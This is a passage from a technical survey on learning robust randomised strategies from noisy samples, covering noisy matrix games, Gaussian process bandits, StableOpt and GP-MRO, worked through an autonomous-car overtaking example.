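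Kawase and Sumita use this to find optimal mixtures in polynomial time for several problems, including choosing a limited number of items, matching workers to jobs, and finding a route whose length depends on the scenario. Finding the best single route is NP-hard even in restricted cases. For packing a knapsack, they can get as close to τ* as desired in time polynomial in the problem size and the accuracy required.

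The method requires additive payoffs, so it does not apply if, for example, a second guard in the same corridor adds no value. In that case, the decision-maker can go back to multiplicative weights with the greedy solver, which guarantees about 63 per cent of τ*.

### Random choice among statistical rules

In the simulated game, the adversary keeps a weight on each parameter because there are few enough to list. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles. Its decision-maker chooses at random among I rules for acting on data, while the parameter can take infinitely many values. The decision-maker therefore keeps a weight on each rule, and the adversary responds with the worst parameter for the current weights. Rules that do badly at that parameter lose weight. The output is the average of the weights over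 all rounds.

They show that if no rule's expected loss can exceed M, then 2M² log I / ε² rounds bring the worst-case expected loss within ε of the lowest that any mixture of the rules can achieve. They also suggest stopping sooner if the upper and lower bounds computed along the way are less than ε apart.

In one example, a policy-maker has estimated the effect of a new policy in one population and must decide whether to adopt it in another. The estimate has a standard error of 1, and the true effects in the two populations may differ by up to 2. Under each of the 500 rules on the menu, the policy-maker adopts the policy if the estimate reaches a certain threshold. With M of about 2.53 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds on a laptop. The algorithm computed a lowest worst-case expected regret of 1.0033, compared with an exact value of 1 over all possible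 rules. When the policy-maker mixes thresholds, the probability of adopting the policy rises gradually with the estimate instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that computing a mixture can take less computation than finding the best single rule. Finding the best single rule takes I worst-case calculations, one for each rule, while the number of rounds for a mixture grows only with log I. But with 500 rules, the best single rule takes 500 calculations and the mixture takes 7,953 rounds. At this accuracy, the formula gives the mixture an advantage only above about 12,000 rules.

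The main application is a choice of where to run an experiment. A policy-maker wants to know whether training in mobile banking helps rural families in Bangladesh who receive money from relatives in Dhaka, and can test it on one of three migration routes. The policy-maker then uses the result to decide whether to offer the training on other routes, where its effect may differ. When only the route most similar to Dhaka–Pabna mattered, the algorithm chose Dhaka–Pabna almost every time. When all 38 other routes mattered, it chose Dhaka–Pabna with a probability of about 0.6. This last case took 1,734 rounds and 2,310 seconds, and the algorithm spent most of that time searching for the worst parameter.

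That search must be reliable, because if it finds only a parameter within δ of the worst, the error limit rises from ε to ε + δ. The early tests of randomised image classifiers went wrong in this way.

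## Learning an unknown objective from noisy samples

The methods for computing a mixture assume that the planner can look up f(x, θ) whenever needed. When each look-up requires simulating an overtake and returns a noisy score, the planner must also decide which overtakes to simulate and how often.

### A payoff table with noisy entries

The simplest plan is to simulate every pair many times, average the scores, and solve the estimated table as if it were exact. If every estimate is within e of the true payoff, the guarantee that the planner calculates for any mixture is within e of its true guarantee. The planner may overestimate the guarantee of the mixture it chooses by up to e and underestimate that of the best mixture by up to e, so the chosen mixture has a true guarantee of at least τ* − 2e.

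Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, give the number of samples this takes. With n actions, m parameters, and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the planner needs

8 log(2nm/δ) / ε²

samples of each pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε/2 of the truth, so the guarantee is within ε of τ*. If the noise has standard deviation s, the number is s² times as large.

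In the car table with s = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,400 simulations of each pair, or 26,300 in total. This is more than the 150 simulations mentioned at the start because those only reduced the standard deviation of each average to 0.1, whereas here all six averages must be within 0.025 of the truth with 95 per cent probability. For the grid of 1,331 pairs, the formula gives about 11.6 million simulations in total.

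A planner can save samples by playing the simulated game directly on the noisy scores. One no-regret learner picks the action, another picks the parameter, and both receive only the score for that pair. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* that the average of the plays is close to an equilibrium after about (n + m)/ε² trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of trials therefore grows with n + m (132 for the driving grid) instead of nm.

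### Tables that need fewer samples

For some payoff tables, any method needs at least about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of an equilibrium. Other tables need fewer, and an instance-dependent bound shows how the number depends on the payoffs.

Tables with a saddle point can be much cheaper to learn. If x* and θ* form a saddle point, the number of samples needed to identify it is, up to logarithmic factors,

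H₁ = Σ over x ≠ x* of 1/(f(x*, θ*) − f(x, θ*))² + Σ over θ ≠ θ* of 1/(f(x*, θ) − f(x*, θ*))².

Only payoffs in the saddle point's own row and column appear in this sum. To confirm a saddle point, the learner needs to check only that no other action does better at θ* and that no other parameter is worse for x*. In the driving grid, that means making 130 comparisons instead of estimating all 1,331 payoffs. The algorithm by Maiti and colleagues repeatedly finds a column where the typical payoff is low and drops the half of the actions that do worst there. It removes columns in a similar way. Its sample count matches an earlier lower bound, so no method can succeed with many fewer samples.

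The formula also shows when this goal is too strict. In the car table with roadworks, braking has a payoff of 0.3 in both columns, so one of the differences is zero and H₁ is infinite. No number of trials can establish that steering left is the worst case for braking, but a planner who brakes anyway loses no payoff.

When the equilibrium is mixed, the number of samples depends on what the learner wants to find. In *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, Maiti and colleagues compare two goals for tables with two rows and two columns. One is a pair of mixed strategies whose payoff against each other is within ε of τ*. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), this takes about

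min { 1/ε², max [ 1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|) ] }

samples, where D = a − b − c + d and Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column. For the two overtakes, |D| = 2 and Δ = 1, so with ε = 0.05 the expression is 10, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

But a planner cannot rely on such a pair. Always overtaking on the left has a payoff of 0.5 against a slower car that steers either way with probability ½, but its worst-case payoff is 0. The planner needs to meet the other goal, which is to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than ε by changing its own. The number of samples this takes still grows as 1/ε² when the equilibrium is mixed, though the constant depends on the table.

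An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose noise leads the planner to estimate a payoff of 1.1 instead of 1 for overtaking on the left when the slower car steers right. The planner's best mixture for the estimated table is to overtake on the left with probability 0.476. Its true guarantee is 0.476, which is 0.024 below τ*. Against the slower car's optimal mixture for the estimated table, its true payoff is 0.501, only 0.001 from τ*. If the planner's error were ten times smaller, the first gap would be about ten times smaller and the second about a hundred times smaller.

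The full car table has a third action, braking, so the planner must also establish that braking does not belong in the mixture. Braking earns 0.2 less than τ* against the adversary's optimal mixture, and the difficulty depends on the size of this gap. If the table has several equilibria, the instance-dependent bound does not improve on 1/ε².

More recently, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, reached a rate of about 1/ε for tables of any size, even with several equilibria. Their algorithm removes one action at a time and checks whether the estimated value changes, until only the support of an equilibrium remains. It then finds the probabilities by solving a series of linear programmes. The guarantee limits only the bias of the estimated equilibrium, so it does not cover errors that cancel out over many runs.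 A planner who wants a reliable mixture from a single run still faces the 1/ε² rate. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that a high-probability guarantee would require running their algorithm several times.

All these results assume that the learner can choose the column, which it cannot do against a real opponent. Payoffs earned while learning also usually count in that setting, so researchers measure Nash regret, which is Tτ* minus the learner's expected total payoff over T rounds. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2025) shows that multiplicative weights and several other standard methods can have a Nash regret of order √T even in two-by-two tables. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this to order log² T for every finite table if the learner sees the opponent's actions.

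A learner can have low regret without having found a good mixture. If the slower car steers right throughout the learning phase, a planner that always overtakes on the left earns 1 every time. Its Nash regret is negative, even though its strategy guarantees a payoff of only 0.

### Why continuous actions need a smoothness assumption

Steering angles and accelerations vary continuously, so the true table has infinitely many rows and columns, and a grid only approximates it. With d coordinates, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of pairs by about 2^d. The driving problem has three coordinates (the autonomous car's steering and acceleration, and the slower car's steering), so each halving makes the table about eight times as large.

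Without further assumptions, no finite number of trials gives a guarantee, even on a very fine grid, because a steering angle between two tested ones could still have any payoff. The learner therefore has to assume that similar pairs have similar payoffs.

A kernel makes this assumption precise. Write z for a pair (x, θ). A kernel k(z, z′) is a measure of similarity between two pairs, scaled here so that k(z, z) = 1. The squared exponential kernel is

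k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Matérn kernels have a further parameter ν for smoothness, with lower values allowing rougher functions.

Every kernel has an associated set of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, f(z) = Σ_i a_i k(z, z_i), and the rest are limits of such sums. Each function has a norm, which for a weighted sum is the square root of Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j). The learner assumes that the norm of f is at most a known number B. It follows that

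|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(z, z′)).

With the squared exponential kernel and B = 1, the payoffs of two pairs a tenth of a length-scale apart differ by at most 0.1.

This assumption excludes some natural objectives. A payoff that jumps from 1 to 0 at the steering angle where the cars touch is discontinuous, so it has no finite norm under either kernel. To use these guarantees, a planner would have to score near misses between 0 and 1 so that the payoff falls gradually.

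The kernel must also allow actions and parameters to interact. Bogunovic and colleagues mention two ways to build a kernel for pairs, by adding a kernel for actions to one for parameters or by multiplying them. The sum produces only functions of the form g(x) + h(θ). The same parameter, the one that minimises h, is then worst for every action, so there is a saddle point and randomising gains nothing. A learner who chose the sum would be assuming that the two overtakes have the same worst parameter, when in fact they have different ones. The product allows the worst parameter to depend on the action.

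### Estimates and confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the unknown payoffs as if they came from a joint normal distribution, in which k(z, z′) is the covariance between the payoffs at z and z′. After t trials at z₁, …, z_t with scores y = (y₁, …, y_t), the model gives each pair z an estimate and an uncertainty:

μ_t(z) = k_t(z)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ y,
σ_t(z)² = k(z, z) − k_t(z)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ k_t(z).

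Here k_t(z) lists the similarities between z and the tested pairs, K_t is the matrix of similarities among the tested pairs, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate μ_t(z) is a weighted sum of the scores. The uncertainty σ_t(z) depends on which pairs were tested, but not on their scores.

Suppose that the first simulated overtake scores 0.8 and that s = 0.5. The formulas then give the following values for other pairs.

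| Similarity to the tested pair | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same pair) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate at the tested pair is below 0.8 because the model starts from an estimate of 0 everywhere and treats part of the score as noise.

The real payoff function need not come from a normal distribution. It can be any fixed function with norm at most B, and the model is then just a way to calculate confidence bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair z and every round t satisfy

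μ_{t−1}(z) − √β_t σ_{t−1}(z) ≤ f(z) ≤ μ_{t−1}(z) + √β_t σ_{t−1}(z).

*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) uses the form √β_t = B + √(2γ_{t−1} + 2 log(1/δ)) for the width, where γ_{t−1} is the maximum information gain from t − 1 trials.

With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the width after the first trial is about 3.8. The payoff at the tested pair then lies between −1.0 and 2.3, which adds nothing if the planner already knows that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bounds become useful only after many trials at similar pairs.

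### How much the samples can reveal

The maximum information gain is

γ_T = max over z₁, …, z_T of ½ log det(I + s⁻² K_T).

If f were drawn from the Gaussian process, this would be the largest possible mutual information between the T scores and the payoffs at the tested pairs.

If there were only one pair to learn about, the maximum gain from T trials would be ½ log(1 + T/s²), which grows very slowly because later trials mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed. If the learner could test T unrelated pairs, the maximum gain would be (T/2) log(1 + 1/s²), with each trial revealing as much as the one before. The car table, treated as six unrelated pairs, behaves like the single-pair case once every payoff has been tried a few times. With s = 0.5, the maximum gain from 60 trials on the table is about 11, compared with 48 for 60 unrelated pairs.

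Smooth functions on a continuous domain lie between these extremes. In 2010, Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bounds on γ_T, which *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) restates. The table compares these bounds with the best current rates.

| Kernel | Bound of 2010 | Current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | (log T)^(d+1) / (log log T)^d |
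| Matérn | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · log T | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |

The Matérn bound improved most. For three coordinates and ν = 2.5, its exponent of T has fallen from about 0.71 to 0.375. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reached the current exponent, up to logarithmic factors, but its proof relied on a property of the kernel. According to *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026), nobody has verified that property for either of the two kernels. The later paper proves the current rates without it and shows that, for either kernel, only the constant factors can still improve.

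### GP-UCB and peaks that are not robust

The best-known way to use the confidence bounds is GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which Srinivas and colleagues analysed in 2010. In each round it tests the point with the highest upper bound. That point either has a high payoff or is still very uncertain, so the trial either finds a good point or lowers a bound that was too high. Over T trials, the total shortfall from the highest payoff is at most of order γ_T √T, so the average shortfall tends to zero if γ_T grows more slowly than √T.

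However, the highest payoff may be the wrong target. Suppose steering at exactly 5 degrees has a payoff of 1, but an error of half a degree either way reduces it to 0.1, while every angle between 11 and 13 degrees has a payoff of at least 0.6. If the car's steering is accurate only to within half a degree, 12 degrees is the robust choice, but GP-UCB concentrates its trials near 5 degrees. Uncertain parameters cause the same problem. If GP-UCB can choose both x and θ, it concentrates on pairs such as "overtake left, steers right" and learns little about what happens when the slower car steers left.

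### StableOpt

Bogunovic and colleagues designed StableOpt to find a robust single action. Their main version protects against a shift in the action itself, such as the steering error in the last example. With an uncertain parameter instead, each round has three steps:

1. For each action, find its lowest upper bound over all parameters. Select the action x_t for which this number is highest.
2. Select the parameter θ_t at which x_t has the lowest lower bound.
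3. Test the pair (x_t, θ_t) and update all the bounds.

The algorithm chooses actions optimistically, using the highest payoffs the evidence allows, and chooses parameters pessimistically. After T rounds, it reports whichever selected action had the highest worst-case lower bound.

For example, suppose that in the car table, payoffs at different pairs are unrelated and the planner tests each selected pair often enough to know its payoff to within 0.1. Every lower bound starts at 0 and every upper bound at 1, and ties go to the option listed first.

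| Test | Worst upper bounds beforehand (left, right, brake) | Selected pair | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Overtake left, steers left | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1, 1, 1 | Overtake right, steers left | 0.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 1, 1 | Overtake right, steers right | 0 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | Brake, steers left | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | Brake, steers right | 0.2 to 0.4 |

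Overtaking on the right goes well in the second test. The pessimistic step then selects the other steering direction, where the overtake fails. After the fifth test, braking is certain to yield at least 0.2 and neither overtake can guarantee more than 0.1, so the planner can stop and report "brake".

### How many samples StableOpt needs

The proof of StableOpt's guarantee needs only the confidence bounds and the definition of γ_T. Suppose all the bounds hold. The best single action guarantees τ, so its upper bounds are all at least τ. StableOpt selects an action x_t whose lowest upper bound is at least as high as the best action's, so the upper bound at (x_t, θ_t) is also at least τ. The lower bound at (x_t, θ_t) is the lowest for x_t, so x_t guarantees at least that value. Therefore x_t falls short of τ by at most the gap between the two bounds at (x_t, θ_t), which is 2√β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t,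 θ_t).

These gaps cannot all stay large, because a trial at an uncertain pair yields a lot of information and the total is at most γ_T. In exact terms, the squares of the uncertainties at the tested pairs add up to at most 2γ_T / log(1 + s⁻²). At least one of the T gaps is no larger than their root mean square, so StableOpt comes within η of τ once

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ 8 / (η² log(1 + s⁻²)).

Since β_T itself grows in proportion to γ_T, the number of samples has to grow as γ_T²/η². For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, this is

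(1/η²) (log 1/η)^(2d),

up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on d.

This describes how the number of samples grows, but it is not a realistic guide to how many to take. For the six unrelated pairs of the car table, with noise of 0.5 and η = 0.05, the condition requires several million trials, while the formula for sampling every pair gives about 26,300.

Bogunovic and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the version in which the action may shift. With the squared exponential kernel, every algorithm needs at least about

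(1/η²) (log 1/η)^(d/2)

samples for some functions. Those functions are nearly flat, apart from a narrow valley into which the adversary can push the reported action. The smoothness assumption limits how narrow a valley of depth η can be. Its width is proportional to 1/√(log 1/η), so there are about (log 1/η)^(d/2) separate places where it could be. Telling a valley of depth η from noise takes about 1/η² samples in each place.

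Bogunovic and colleagues describe the two bounds as nearly matching, which is true of the factor 1/η² but less true of the logarithmic factors. With d = 3 and η = 0.01, these are about 9,500 in the upper bound and about 10 in the lower.

For Matérn kernels, the gap was much wider in 2018. StableOpt needs γ_T to grow more slowly than √T. For three coordinates and ν = 2.5, the 2010 bound on γ_T had an exponent of 0.71, so it gave no guarantee. With the current exponent of 0.375, StableOpt needs about η⁻⁸ samples, while the lower bound is η^(−2−d/ν), or η^(−3.2) in this example.

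### Tighter bounds since 2018

Part of the remaining gap comes from the width of the confidence bounds. Takeno and colleagues explain that β_t has to grow with γ_t because the learner uses earlier scores to decide what to test next. For example, if an unlucky first score makes a good overtake look bad, the learner may not test it again and correct the error. When the choice of tests does not depend on the scores, the width on a finite set of N points can be B + √(2 log(2N/δ)), which does not grow with γ_t.

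One way to choose tests without looking at the scores is to always test the most uncertain point. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) showed that this method gets close to the highest payoff with a nearly optimal number of samples, of order γ_T/η² instead of γ_T²/η².

The same reasoning applies to robust problems. Uncertainty never increases with more trials, so the largest remaining uncertainty is at most the average over the tested points. The learner therefore knows the payoff everywhere with error of order √(γ_T/T), up to logarithmic factors. As with noisy tables, if every estimate is within e of the truth, the action with the best estimated worst case guarantees at least τ − 2e. For the squared exponential kernel, this lowers the exponent of the logarithm from 2d to d. For Matérn kernels, the number of samples becomes about η^(−2−d/ν), which matches the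 lower bound for robust problems up to logarithmic factors.

However, such a learner spreads its trials over the whole domain, including actions that already look hopeless. Takeno and colleagues avoid this for standard, non-robust optimisation by data thinning. After each score y, the learner draws an artificial error ξ with the same variance as the noise and records both y + ξ and y − ξ. If y is 0.8 and ξ is 0.3, these are 1.1 and 0.5. For normally distributed noise, the errors in the two records are independent, so the learner can use one record to decide what to test next and the other to calculate narrow confidence bounds. Each record has twice the noise variance of the original score. The learner must also know the variance of the original noise, which is plausible for some laboratory instruments but doubtful when a person scores simulated overtakes.

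Lower bounds have also improved. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) raises the exponent of the logarithm from d/2 to d, apart from log-log factors, when the learner maximises the payoff over the surface of a sphere. This matches the best algorithms for that case. Iwazaki does not prove the same result for ordinary regions such as a cube, and notes that the known bounds for robust problems still leave a gap. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) shows that on a fixed compact domain the total shortfall over T trials must be at least of order √(Tγ_T / log T) in the worst case. The information gain γ_T therefore reflects the difficulty of the standard problem, not just a weakness in the proofs.

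*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) looks for an action that is good enough instead of the one with the best worst-case outcome.

### Why more samples do not take StableOpt beyond τ

StableOpt reports a single action, so it cannot guarantee more than τ, however many samples it has. In the car table, τ is 0.3 and τ* is 0.5.

Computing a mixture from StableOpt's data afterwards does not solve the problem. The five tests on the car table did not include overtaking on the left when the slower car steers right, which is the case where that overtake succeeds. Further rounds would not include it either, because StableOpt would keep testing braking. The worst upper bound for braking cannot fall below 0.3 as long as the bounds hold, while the one for overtaking on the left is already 0.1. These data show only that the untested payoff is between 0 and 1, which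 is not enough to be sure that any mixture guarantees more than braking does.

This is efficient for StableOpt because the planner must take the same action every time, so one bad parameter is enough to rule an action out. A mixed strategy can still use such an action.

A similar difference appears in repeated games. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito and colleagues (2026) obtain regret of order log T against the best guarantee that a single action can give, but that guarantee can be well below the value of the game. To approach τ* from noisy samples, a learner must choose its tests by what an action adds to a mixture, as GP-MRO does and StableOpt does not.

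## GP-MRO: learning a robust mixed strategy

StableOpt cannot find the best mixture in the car table because it never tries overtaking on the left when the slower car steers right. GP-MRO, which Sessa and colleagues designed to learn mixed strategies, does try this combination. When the objective is known, a simulated game between a learner and an adversary works. GP-MRO uses the same game, but both players use upper confidence bounds in place of the true payoffs.

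### One round of the algorithm

Let u_{t−1}(x, θ) be the upper confidence bound after t − 1 trials. It equals μ_{t−1}(x, θ) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x, θ), or 1 if that sum is higher than 1. Here β_t multiplies the uncertainty directly, so it corresponds to √β_t in the analysis of StableOpt. Round t has four steps:

1. The adversary gives each parameter θ_i a weight w_t(i) proportional to exp(−η Σ_{j<t} u_{j−1}(x_j, θ_i)).
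2. The learner chooses the action x_t that maximises Σ_i w_t(i) u_{t−1}(x, θ_i).
3. The learner tests x_t at the parameter θ_t where σ_{t−1}(x_t, θ) is greatest.
4. The learner adds the noisy score to the data and updates every estimate and uncertainty.

After T rounds, the output is the uniform distribution over x_1, …, x_T.

For each past action, step 1 uses the upper bound from just before that action was tried. Sessa and colleagues also give a recursive formula for the weights, but it uses the bound from just after the trial, so the two are not quite equivalent. Their proof covers the version in step 1.

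Suppose, as in the StableOpt example, that payoffs at different pairs in the car table are unrelated, each test narrows the payoff to within 0.1, and ties go to the option listed first. With η = 0.5, the game begins as follows.

| Round | Weight on steering left | Weighted upper bounds (left, right, brake) | Tested pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1 | Overtake left, steers left |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55, 1, 1 | Overtake right, steers left |
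| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55, 1, 1 | Overtake right, steers right |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55, 0.55, 1 | Brake, steers left |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.70 | Brake, steers right |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.48, 0.62, 0.40 | Overtake right, steers left |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.40 | Overtake left, steers right |

GP-MRO's first five tests are the same as StableOpt's. StableOpt then keeps testing braking, but GP-MRO goes back to the overtakes. Overtaking on the right is the best response in round 6, which shifts weight towards the slower car steering right. Overtaking on the left still has an upper bound of 1 when the slower car steers right, so GP-MRO chooses it in round 7. The outcome of that overtake when the slower car steers left is already known, so GP-MRO tests it with the car steering right and finds the payoff of 1 that makes the overtake useful in a mixture. After that, GP-MRO alternates between the two sides.

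### Why one trial per round is enough

The multiplicative weights update requires a payoff for x_t at each of the m parameters, and testing x_t at all of them would take m trials per round. The adversary instead uses upper bounds, which the Gaussian process provides for every pair of input and parameter, tested or not.

The upper bound at (x_t, θ) exceeds the true payoff by at most 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t, θ). Since the learner tests the parameter with the greatest uncertainty, this limit is largest at the tested parameter. As in the analysis of StableOpt, the uncertainty at the tested pairs has to shrink on average because the total information gain is limited. The average overestimate therefore becomes small at all m parameters.

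Testing at the worst parameter would not have this effect. Suppose there are roadworks on the right, so overtaking on the right scores 0 in both columns. The learner has found that this overtake fails when the slower car steers right, and keeps testing it only there, so the upper bound on its score when the car steers left stays at 1. The learner would then mix the two overtakes evenly and expect a payoff of about 0.5 in both columns. But both overtakes fail if the slower car steers left, so the mixture's worst-case payoff is 0.

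The guarantee of a mixture, unlike that of a single action, depends on how well each action performs at the parameters where the others perform poorly.

The learner can run fewer trials than rounds by skipping the trial whenever the greatest uncertainty at x_t is negligible, as Sessa and colleagues do in some of their driving simulations. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.005 and β_t = 2, the overestimate in a skipped round is at most 0.02.

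### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem applies to payoffs between 0 and 1, finitely many parameters, and an objective whose norm is at most a known number B. The model has a noise parameter λ ≥ 1, which takes the place of s² in the formulas for the estimate, the uncertainty and the information gain. It can differ from the true noise variance s². The learner sets η = √(8 log m / T) and

β_t = B + (s/√λ) √(2(γ_{t−1} + log(1/δ))).

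Sessa and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output guarantees at least τ* − ε if

T ≥ (1/ε²) ( log(m)/2 + β_T √(32λγ_T log m) + 16β_T²λγ_T ).

For the proof, suppose that all the confidence bounds hold, which has probability at least 1 − δ. Let A be what the learner appears to earn per round:

A = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i w_t(i) u_{t−1}(x_t, θ_i).

Optimism ensures that τ* is at most A. An optimal mixture has a worst-case payoff of τ*, so its payoff averaged over the weights w_t is at least τ* in every round. Replacing true payoffs with upper bounds cannot lower that average. The learner picks the action with the highest weighted upper bound, so that bound is at least τ* in every round.

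What remains is to show that A is not far above the output's true guarantee. The adversary finds the worst parameter only gradually, and the regret bound for multiplicative weights limits what this costs:

A ≤ min over θ of (1/T) Σ_t u_{t−1}(x_t, θ) + √(log m / 2T).

The upper bounds change as data come in, but the regret bound does not require a fixed payoff table. It requires only payoffs between 0 and 1, so the learner caps the upper bounds at 1.

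The upper bounds also overstate the true payoffs. At any fixed θ, the average overstatement is at most

(1/T) Σ_t 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t, θ) ≤ (2β_T/T) Σ_t σ_{t−1}(x_t, θ_t) ≤ 4β_T √(λγ_T/T).

The first inequality holds because GP-MRO chooses the most uncertain parameter and β_t never decreases. The second holds because the squared uncertainties at the tested pairs sum to at most 4λγ_T when λ ≥ 1, so the uncertainties sum to at most √(4λγ_T T) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

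Combining these results gives

min over θ of E f(x, θ) ≥ τ* − √(log m / 2T) − 4β_T √(λγ_T/T).

Requiring the two error terms to add up to at most ε, and squaring, gives the condition on T.

### How many samples the theorem requires

With the illustrative values β_T = 2, γ_T = 10, λ = 1, m = 30 and ε = 0.1, the three terms in the bracket are about 1.7, 66 and 640, and dividing their sum by ε² gives about 70,800 samples. Only the first term would remain if the learner knew the objective. The last term, which comes from having to learn the payoffs, makes up over 90 per cent of the total.

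The value β_T = 2 is lower than the theorem allows. With B = 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for β_T gives about 6.1, and the number of samples rises to about 615,000. The table compares these figures with the conditions given earlier for other methods.

| Method | Target | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights with a known objective | Mixture | 170 rounds, no samples |
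| StableOpt, β_T as above (2) | Single action | 46,200 |
| GP-MRO, β_T = 2 | Mixture | 70,800 |
| GP-MRO, β_T from the formula | Mixture | 615,000 |
| Sampling every pair of a 100 × 30 grid | Mixture | 28 million |

With the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, GP-MRO needs

(1/ε²) ( log m + (log 1/ε)^d √(log m) + (log 1/ε)^(2d) )

samples, up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on d. For small ε, the last part dominates, and it is the same as StableOpt's requirement. By these bounds, learning a good mixture takes about as many samples as learning a good single action, although the mixture has the more ambitious target.

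The theorem shares StableOpt's weakness with rough functions. For the Matérn kernel with three coordinates and ν = 2.5, GP-MRO also needs about ε⁻⁸ samples, even with the current bound on γ_T.

As with single actions, a learner who always tests the most uncertain pair and then solves the estimated game can get a better rate than GP-MRO. The number of samples is again about 16β²λγ_T/ε², but β no longer grows with γ_T. For a grid of 3,000 pairs and the values above, β is about 5.8, and the learner needs about 545,000 samples instead of 615,000. The advantage is small here but grows with γ_T. However, GP-MRO soon stops choosing hopeless actions, though the bounds do not show how much this helps in practice.

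### Two synthetic tests

Sessa and colleagues ran GP-MRO on two artificial problems, with far fewer samples than the theorem requires.

| | Random function | Polynomial with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 points between −1 and 1 | Grid of 10,000 points in the plane |
| Parameters | 30 points between −1 and 1 | 100 random shifts of length at most 1 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel | Linear times squared exponential | Matérn, fitted by maximum likelihood |
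| Samples | 40 | 200 |

They drew the random function from a Gaussian process and gave the algorithms the correct kernel. The polynomial is a standard test function for robust optimisation, which Bogunovic and colleagues had also used to test StableOpt. The learner picks a point x, the adversary shifts it by θ, and the payoff is the polynomial's value at x − θ.

The experiments compared GP-MRO with three other methods. StableOpt looked for the best robust action, and GP-UCB looked for the highest payoff regardless of robustness. RandMaxMin chose between the points reported by StableOpt and GP-UCB with equal probability in each round, then returned the uniform distribution over its choices. Comparing GP-MRO with RandMaxMin tests whether any random choice is enough or the mixture has to be designed. The multiplicative-weights method of Chen and colleagues, which had full access to the true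 function, served as a benchmark for what was achievable.

In both tests, GP-MRO's strategy had a higher worst-case expected payoff than all three competitors. On the random function, StableOpt converged to the best single action, while GP-MRO put most of its probability on the two ends of the interval, −1 and 1. On the polynomial, StableOpt again found the best robust point, while GP-MRO mixed points from that region with points close to the global maximum. The points near the maximum are risky alone, because a shift can push the decision-maker off the peak, but they raise the average payoff if no single shift gives a low payoff at every point in the mixture.

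The learner made 40 trials on the random function, which has 3,000 pairs, and 200 on the polynomial, which has a million. It therefore relies heavily on the smoothness assumption, which the random-function test favours by supplying the right kernel.

The theorem does not explain these results. With β_T = 2 and γ_T = 10, it limits the shortfall to about 4.2 after 40 samples and 1.9 after 200, but the shortfall cannot exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The experimenters also set β_T to 2 by hand for every algorithm instead of using the theorem's value, which they found overly conservative, as others had before them. The tests are evidence that the method works on two problems, without a stated probability that the confidence bounds held.

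*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) addresses the same mismatch between theory and practice. Its method draws β at random in each round, from a distribution based on the chi-squared distribution. The average β is not excessively large, and the method still has a bound on its expected regret when finding a single solution. Extending this bound to GP-MRO would require a new proof, because GP-MRO's current proof needs all the confidence bounds to hold at once.

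### Weighing the worst case against the average case

A planner may have some idea of what usually happens and not want to ignore it. Sessa and colleagues describe usual conditions by a fixed distribution Q over the parameters and choose a weight χ between 0 and 1 for the worst case. The learner then maximises

W(P) = (1 − χ) · E f(x, θ) with θ from Q + χ · min over θ of E f(x, θ),

with x drawn from P in both terms. Setting χ = 1 gives the original problem.

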